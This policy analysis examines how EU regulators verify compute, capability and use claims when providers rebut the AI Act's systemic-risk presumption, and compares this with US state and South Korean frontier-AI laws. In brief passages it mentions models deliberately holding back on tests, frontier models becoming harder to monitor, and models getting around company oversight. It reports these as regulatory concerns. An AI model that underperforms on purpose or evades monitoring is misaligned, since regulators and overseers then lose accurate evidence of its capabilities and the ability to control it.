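Counting only the synthetic tokens that were kept, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The Commission requires counting all the tokens generated, which raises the total to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But an inspector who examined the finished training data would find only the one trillion synthetic tokens that were kept, and would need the company's logs to learn about the other nine trillion.

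Whether compute counts also depends on why the company discarded the data. The Commission excludes experiments in generating synthetic data "that fail and whose results are discarded". If the company had judged the whole batch useless and deleted it, none of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP would count. Such rules give any company close to the threshold a reason to classify its work favourably.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

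Providers may estimate compute by any method, and the Commission describes two. The architecture-based method works from the design of the model and the amount of training data, as in the example above. The hardware-based method works from the use of the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations each chip could perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieved on average. Suppose the same company trained its model on 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 33 days. The Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that:

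8,000 × (2.85 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The two methods draw on different records, so a regulator can use one to check the other. The number of chips and the length of the run should appear in invoices or cluster logs, and a cloud company that rented out the chips will have its own copy. Average utilisation is harder to confirm because it comes from the developer's monitoring. If the chips had averaged 52% utilisation, the total would have been 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

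The Commission would accept the company's estimate even so. It asks only that an estimate be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stand for as much as:

1.3 × (9.0 × 10^24) = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP

The margin allows for error in the estimate but does not raise the legal threshold. If the company later finds that it used 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies and it has to notify the Commission. It may have to notify earlier, because the Commission expects a notification once a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. If every value within the margin were equally probable, a model reported at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would have a 31% chance of being over the threshold. It is debatable whether that counts as "reasonably likely", and a careful company would measure again or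 notify anyway.

An estimate settles the matter only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or above about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Between those figures, the Commission would have to examine the estimate's assumptions, which providers are expected to document.

Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but not the tokens used to train it. Outsiders can usually check neither for a closed model. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

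Even so, compute is the easiest of the disputed facts to establish, and for many models an error of 30% would make no difference. But a rebuttal rarely depends on compute, because a provider that contests the systemic-risk presumption has normally accepted the compute figure and is arguing about what the model can do.

### Why it is hard to prove that a model can't do something

One good translation into German proves that a model can translate into German, but one bad translation is much weaker evidence that it can't. The tester may have prompted the model badly, allowed too little room for an answer or withheld a tool it needed. A weak test therefore understates what a model can do. For example, DeepSeek-R1 did poorly in the JRC study on high-impact capabilities, where it kept running out of tokens.

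Refusals cause a similar problem. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline a test question that it could have answered. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model was able but unwilling to answer. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer.

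A provider seeking to rebut the presumption would prefer a score that understates its model's capability. Suppose the model answers 90 of 200 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and refuses 50. The provider could report 45% by counting refusals as failures, 60% by leaving them out, or 70% by counting them as correct, as OpenAI does. To know which figure to believe, the Commission would need the individual results or a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

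More testing narrows the uncertainty without removing it. If a model fails the same kind of task 300 times in a row, a tester can be fairly confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail every time in only about one series in twenty:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

But that result covers only tasks of that kind, presented in that way. A different instruction or a little more training might change the rate, and the number of tasks one could try is unlimited.

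Developers of narrow models have an easier case to make, because they only have to show that the model performs poorly on other tasks. A reasonable range of tests can show this.

The best evidence comes from how the model is built. If a chess model can only output moves, it can't write an essay, and an inspector can confirm this from the code without running any tests. It is harder to show that a transcription model is narrow, because its output is text, which can contain anything. Inspecting the training data would help, as would having outsiders try seriously to make the model do other tasks. If skilled testers with full access can't get a decent summary or translation out of it, that is much stronger evidence than low scores reported by the developer, who had no reason to try hard.

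Forecasts filed before training are even weaker evidence. Suppose three smaller models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 35%, 45% and 55% on a benchmark. The score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for a model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 69%. The Commission can rerun the tests on the three smaller models and check the arithmetic, but it can't check whether the trend will continue or how much fine-tuning and tools will improve the finished model.

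A forecast can at least be checked against the later result. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal and the model then scores 85%, the provider must notify the Commission again, because a fact behind the decision has changed substantially. This safeguard works only if the provider repeats the tests and reports the results.

### Who holds the records of use

In principle, a company has good records of whether it uses a model only internally. Access logs show which staff used the model, and permission settings show which of the company's systems it could reach, but neither necessarily shows what the work was for. A log may record that someone in the personnel department sent the model 40 documents, but not that they were job applications and that the model's answers decided who got an interview. Under recital 97, that purpose determines whether the use is exempt or brings the model under the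 Act.

The Commission also has few ways to learn about a purely internal model. No customer can contradict the company's account and no outside researcher can test the model, which leaves employees as the other source of information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on another company's model.

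A regulator can confirm user numbers more easily because more parties hold part of the record. The provider has account databases and invoices, and its customers have their own contracts and usage logs. User numbers for open models are harder to confirm because only the companies that host the models have any count.

Downstream companies can also supply evidence about generality. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that Article 89(2) allows them to complain that a provider has breached its duties under Articles 53 to 55. Suppose a developer calls its model a transcription tool, but a software company that built a chatbot on the model complains that it received no documentation. The chatbot would be strong evidence against the developer's claim that the model is narrow.

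All these facts can change quickly. If the Commission accepted a provider's rebuttal, the provider must report substantial changes. But if a developer decided for itself that its model was narrow or internal, there is no Commission decision to update, so the developer has to notice the change and start complying unprompted. The Commission may therefore learn more about models it has exempted than about models it was never told about.

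### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission has had the power to enforce Chapter V, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It has also warned that providers who don't follow the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

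Most of the formal powers apply only to providers of general-purpose models, so a developer can contest them by denying that it is one.

| Power | What it allows | If the developer says it has no general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and information | The developer can argue that the article does not apply to it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that may include source code | The same, though the Commission can test a publicly available product as any customer could |
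| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission would have to establish that the model is general-purpose |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Prompt the Commission to act, including by designating a model | The panel needs no cooperation from the developer |

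The wording matters most for information requests, because they usually come first. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request documents from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". Read strictly, this wording would require the Commission to know that a model is general-purpose before it could request the information needed to find out.

A court would probably not accept this, since any company could then block an inquiry by asserting the point in dispute. The more sensible reading is that the Commission may ask for information when it has reasonable grounds to think that a model is general-purpose. It would have those grounds for a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A request would be harder to justify for a protein model like ESM3, which probably does not meet the indicative criterion, or for a model that a company says it has never placed on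 the market, since the company would then also deny being a provider.

Refusing to answer would still be risky. If the model turned out to be general-purpose, the company could be fined for ignoring the request as well as for the missing documentation. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a developer whose model really is narrow, a short reply describing the model and giving some test results would cost less than a lawsuit about Article 91.

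Cloud companies may hold the best independent record of how much compute a developer used, but Article 91 covers the model's provider and does not mention the company that rented out the chips.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose status and systemic risk.

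The Commission sent requests, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies around the world, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them. It is also not public whether any recipient replied that it had no general-purpose model. Such a reply would have been the first test of Article 91. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the Commission has opened a formal investigation.

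After the hacking incidents, the Commission first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

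The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for rebuttals too, because reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out whether it was unable to pass a test or held back. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and released it anyway.

### Getting inside the model

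If documents are not enough, the European Commission can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When evaluating a model, the Commission can ask for the source code, the parameters and the infrastructure that runs the model. The access it asks for can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the testers ask.

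These rules address several problems with proving that a model lacks an ability. Testers who have the parameters can train the model a little further to see whether a supposedly missing skill appears, and they can look for restrictions that might explain a low score. If the provider can't see the tests, it can't prepare the model for them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible but may be difficult to apply, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models do so for the companies that make them.

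Several other provisions affect a provider that gave a misleading account of its model. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It has five years to impose a fine. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

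But the regulation implements Articles 92 and 101 and does not cover rebuttals under Article 52, which still has no detailed procedure. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, so it could presumably do so while a rebuttal is pending, if the model already exists. It has no obligation to do so, and its evaluation unit is small.

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see unreleased models, training data and logs of internal use, how long they should stay, and what a provider may redact from their reports.

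Embedded evaluators could confirm much of what the Commission now takes on trust, including the discarded synthetic data and the purpose of internal work. The AI Office has begun to work out who would qualify. In July 2026 it discussed with 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. However, its workshops concern models with systemic risk, so a developer that says its model is narrow, or not on the market, would have no embedded evaluators.

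### No list and no known rebuttal

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Some websites refer to a list from May 2026, but the European Commission's own page on Article 52 did not link to one as of 25 October 2026, and no official list has been found elsewhere.

The absence of a list is a little surprising, because there should be models to put on it. The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025, and it expected providers already training a model with systemic risk on that date to notify it within two weeks. It has also confirmed that it has been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. Article 52(6) protects trade secrets, which might justify leaving out details such as the exact compute, but hardly the name of a model on public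 sale.

No decision on a rebuttal is publicly known either. Perhaps no provider has tried, or the results are confidential. A complete list would help to distinguish these possibilities, because if a well-known model above 10^25 FLOP were missing from it, the provider would probably have either won a rebuttal or failed to notify the regulator.

### Which mistake is worse?

When the Commission can't verify a claim, it will sometimes make the wrong decision. It may exempt a dangerous model from the rules on systemic risk, or apply them to a harmless one. Making one mistake less likely generally makes the other more likely, unless the evidence improves.

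A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the harm that the duties would prevent if it is, and B the cost of imposing them on a harmless model. The Commission should reject the rebuttal when:

p × D > (1 − p) × B

Suppose the duties cost a provider €5 million and would prevent €500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The regulator should then reject the rebuttal if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If the duties would prevent only €20 million of harm, that threshold rises to 20%. Nobody knows these figures for a real model, but because the threshold is lower when more harm is at stake, there is reason to demand stronger proof for a model near the frontier than for one plainly behind it.

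Wrongly freeing a provider from the obligations is also harder to discover and correct than wrongly imposing them. A provider that wrongly has to comply knows it and will complain, but when a provider is wrongly free, the first sign of the mistake may be the harm itself. If the model's parameters are public by then, the Commission can't recall the copies. These are good reasons to place the burden of proof on the provider, as Article 52 does.

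Excessive caution about exempting models can also let real dangers through. As the 10^25 threshold ages, a growing number of ordinary models exceed it, and each refusal to exempt one adds reports that the AI Office has to read. A small staff that supervises a hundred ordinary models has less time for the few that pose serious risks.

If the Commission wrongly believes that a transcription model below 10^25 FLOP is narrow, the main loss is some paperwork. It makes sense to take most developers of models below that threshold at their word and check the few about whom somebody complains. When a developer submits a rebuttal for a model close to the frontier, the Commission's own testers should have full access to the model before the Commission decides.

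Confidentiality makes both mistakes harder to learn from. Article 78 of the Act protects business secrets, and companies would disclose much less to the Commission without it. But if nobody outside sees the decisions, the next provider can't find out which benchmarks persuaded the Commission, and researchers can't point out that it relied on a bad one. Two providers with equally good evidence could get different answers without either knowing. The Digital Markets Act handles this better because it requires the Commission to publish its gatekeeper decisions with business secrets removed, so other companies can find out how Microsoft won its case for Bing.

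The Commission could publish short summaries of its Article 52 decisions, giving the type of argument, the tests, the models it used for comparison and the outcome. Readers might still be able to identify a provider whose name was left out, since only a few dozen companies train models of this size. Later providers would also learn from the published tests where a low score helps their case, so the Commission would have to keep changing the tests.

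## How do laws outside the EU separate general from narrow models?

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. None has a rebuttal procedure like the one in Article 52 of the EU AI Act. California and New York make generality part of the definition of a covered model, so a narrow model falls outside their laws however much compute its developer used. South Korea's law has no such condition, and whether it covers a system depends instead on how advanced and risky the system is.

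### California's three-part definition

California's law on frontier models, known as SB 53, received the governor's approval on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must meet three conditions:

- its training data is a broad data set
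- its design aims at "generality of output"
- it is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks

Compute is therefore part of SB 53's fixed definition of a frontier model. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train a foundation model has trained a frontier model, even if dozens of better ones are on sale. The developer cannot avoid that classification by arguing that others have overtaken its model, which is probably the most promising argument for rebutting the EU's presumption. California also cannot designate a model below the threshold. The Legislature accepted in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left them to future legislation.

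SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data, which can decide whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. The list opens with "shall include", so it may not be exhaustive, but a developer that crosses 10^26 operations only because of synthetic data could reasonably argue that the law doesn't cover it.

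### "Designed for" and "capable of"

The second condition, that a model be "designed for" general output, gives a narrow purpose more weight in California than it has in the EU. "Designed for" refers at least partly to the developer's aims, whereas Article 3(63) of the AI Act depends on what a model is "capable of", whatever its developer intended. A company that trained a model on recordings and transcripts to produce transcripts can argue that it never designed the model for general output. A model that fails this condition is not a foundation model, since the definition requires all three.

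The third condition is broader than its EU counterpart, because a model can be adaptable to tasks it can't yet perform if some further training would teach it to do so. A large transcription model might well meet this condition.

A company that trains a general language model and then specialises it for drafting contracts has a weaker argument from purpose. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". If the model was general after its main training run, the company became a frontier developer before specialising it. The Legislature also directed that SB 53 be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", so a court would probably consider the breadth of the training data as well as the company's marketing.

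Under SB 53, a developer that considers its model too narrow to be covered files nothing. A dispute would arise only if the state's Attorney General sued, since nobody else can seek the civil penalties. As the plaintiff, the Attorney General would normally have to prove that the model meets the definition. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof for whistleblower claims, where the developer must justify its action by "clear and convincing evidence" once the whistleblower shows that a protected report contributed to a reprisal, but it has no similar rule for whether a model is covered.

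### Revenue in place of users

SB 53 has no test based on the number of users. Its heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before or on release | Publish a short report on the model, including its intended uses | Add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments |
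| At all times | Report critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
| Civil penalty under the chapter on frontier models | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The test counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so it can be a poor measure of how widely a model is used. A conglomerate that earns $600 million from shipping would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model for ten customers, while a start-up with $400 million in revenue and 50 million users would not. But the test is easy to apply, because companies know last year's revenue and auditors have often checked it.

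One outside customer is enough to trigger the report on release, because to "deploy" a model means to make it available to "a third party", except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer that gives a model to a testing company to evaluate has therefore not deployed it.

### Internal use in California

A company that keeps a frontier model to itself does not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires on release, but the law's other rules still apply because the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. If it is a large frontier developer, its safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased parameters from theft and reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months,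 or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

This avoids the EU's dispute over whether internal use places a model on the market. California also doesn't need an exemption for harmless office work. The bank's memo summariser, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is below California's threshold by a factor of about 140.

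### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

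The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer, so compute has the same role and the same arguments about a narrow purpose apply. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal risks. But the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It does not cover a model that a laboratory trains and uses only in Texas, but it probably would if a few employees used the model in Manhattan.

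Universities accredited in New York are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, although few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

In New York, a company could also dispute whether the law covers its model before the Attorney General sues. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, and the office publishes a list of those who have filed. If a company doesn't file because it considers its model narrow, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only "after notice and hearing", and the company could contest coverage at that hearing. The office may also make rules to implement the Act, so it could perhaps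 explain what "generality of output" means.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Executive Order 14110, now revoked, had a separate threshold for biological models, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has one.

### South Korea: three conditions at once

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The implementing rules put that level at 10^26 FLOP and add two conditions. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

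Compute is thus one of several conditions. The second condition resembles the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, but South Korea makes it part of the test for coverage, whereas an EU provider has to raise it as a rebuttal. A company whose model has fallen well behind those models can therefore conclude, without persuading anyone first, that Article 32 doesn't apply.

These conditions don't mention generality, so narrowness can help a company only indirectly. A system that does one thing may be less likely to affect people widely, but a narrow system that controlled a power grid could affect nearly everyone. Having very few users can also help indirectly, because such a system will usually have less effect.

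The rules as written are clearer about internal use. The duties apply to businesses that develop and provide AI, and to businesses that use AI provided by others in their own products and services. A laboratory that never provides its model to anyone seems to fall outside both groups.

A business first assesses for itself whether Article 32 applies. The Ministry of Science and ICT supervises the Act and can investigate and order corrections. Ignoring an order carries a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A business can ask the ministry to confirm in advance whether its system counts as "high-impact" AI, a separate category that covers fields such as health care and lending. Article 32 has no such procedure, although its conditions on technology and risk are at least as hard to apply.

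### The federal bills pending in Washington

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before them. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They compare what the regulator could do to a covered model, but do not give the thresholds for coverage or a procedure for contesting coverage.

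Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It took much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Coverage depended on thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise by rule (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Compute was therefore part of a fixed test that an official could relax for everyone. A developer could have asked for higher thresholds when the Under Secretary invited comments on a proposed rule, but this would be slower than a rebuttal and less tailored to the individual developer. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version may differ on these points.

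An even earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would have exempted small companies from the duties on frontier developers, whereas the state laws only reduce those duties.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If approval depends only on release, a model kept inside the company would not need it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment", so keeping a model internal would not avoid testing. Each proposal's definition of a covered model determines how it treats narrow models and whether compute is a presumption, a fixed limit or one condition among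 several.

A developer could probably contest coverage in court even without a special procedure, because US law generally allows companies to challenge a federal agency's final decisions. That may not help much if the company has to wait months to release a model.

As Hashim and colleagues point out, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A model outside a federal definition could therefore still be covered in California or New York. The proposals lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would probably have to reintroduce them.

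### Fixed definitions and rebuttals compared

| Law | Role of compute | Other conditions | Who decides whether the model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Rebuttable presumption above 10^25 FLOP | The model is general-purpose | The Commission, if the provider files arguments |
| California, SB 53 | Part of a fixed definition, above 10^26 | The model is a foundation model | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues |
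| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, and a link to New York | The developer, then the state office after a hearing, or a court |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | One condition among several, from 10^26 | Most advanced technology; wide and serious effects | The business, under the ministry's supervision |

A fixed definition is easiest to apply when it depends on numbers. The developer of a general chatbot can calculate before training whether SB 53 will cover the model, and officials don't have to assess arguments about benchmarks. But the definition keeps covering models that have become ordinary until the Legislature changes it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report.

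California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* tasks the state's Department of Technology with reviewing the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and should favour definitions that are simple, let developers know early whether they are covered, and let outsiders verify the answer. The review does not include the definition of a foundation model, which contains the vague phrase "designed for generality of output". That phrase is hard for outsiders to verify because they can rarely establish what a developer intended.

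A rebuttal procedure deals better with unusual models and can settle a dispute before anyone sues, but it takes up officials' time. Suppose 30 providers contest the EU presumption in one year and each case takes two officials six weeks. Those cases would require 360 weeks of work, enough to occupy about eight full-time staff from an evaluation unit of 36.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, regard compute as a good first filter but too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs. They argue that if precautionary measures depend on compute alone, it should be possible to remove them later when they prove unnecessary. This supports a rebuttal procedure most strongly where crossing the threshold has expensive consequences, as it does in the EU. Wrongly covering a harmless model does less damage in California, which mainly requires disclosure and lets large developers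 define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The EU's procedure offers little advantage over California's for narrow models, because under both laws developers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to their model. An optional advance ruling, like South Korea's for high-impact AI, would suit these developers better. They could request a ruling when they needed certainty, and the regulator would not have to examine every model above the threshold.

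### One transcription model under three laws

Take a company that trains a speech-transcription model with 670 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.7 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

At 25 tokens per second of speech, the 50 trillion tokens used to train such a model would be about 560 million hours of recordings, or fewer hours repeated many times. Any regulator would reasonably suspect that a company spending so much to train it had built something broader. But suppose that skilled testers confirm that the model only transcribes speech, and that the company sells it in Europe, California and South Korea.

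In the EU, the model is at 20 times the systemic-risk threshold, but it is too narrow to be general-purpose, like the Commission's transcription example. The company therefore has no notification to make and no presumption to rebut.

The model was trained with twice the compute that California's SB 53 requires for a frontier model. Its training recordings may be varied enough to count as a broad data set, and it may be adaptable to other tasks. But the company did not design it for generality of output, so it is neither a foundation model nor a frontier model, and SB 53 imposes no duties for it even if the company earns billions.

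South Korea's law gives the least certain result of the three. The model meets the compute condition, and showing that it only transcribes would not exempt the company. The company could argue that transcription is not the most advanced AI technology, but that is hard to argue when it has just trained the world's largest transcription model. A better argument is that errors in meeting notes don't seriously affect anyone's life or rights. That argument would be much weaker if hospitals and emergency call centres across the country relied on transcripts from the same model.

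If the company had built the transcriber on a general language model, so that it could also summarise, translate and answer questions, it would be general-purpose under EU law and the company would have had to notify the Commission. In California, the company would have little chance of denying that it had trained a frontier model. In South Korea, the extra abilities would matter only if they made the system more advanced or more dangerous.
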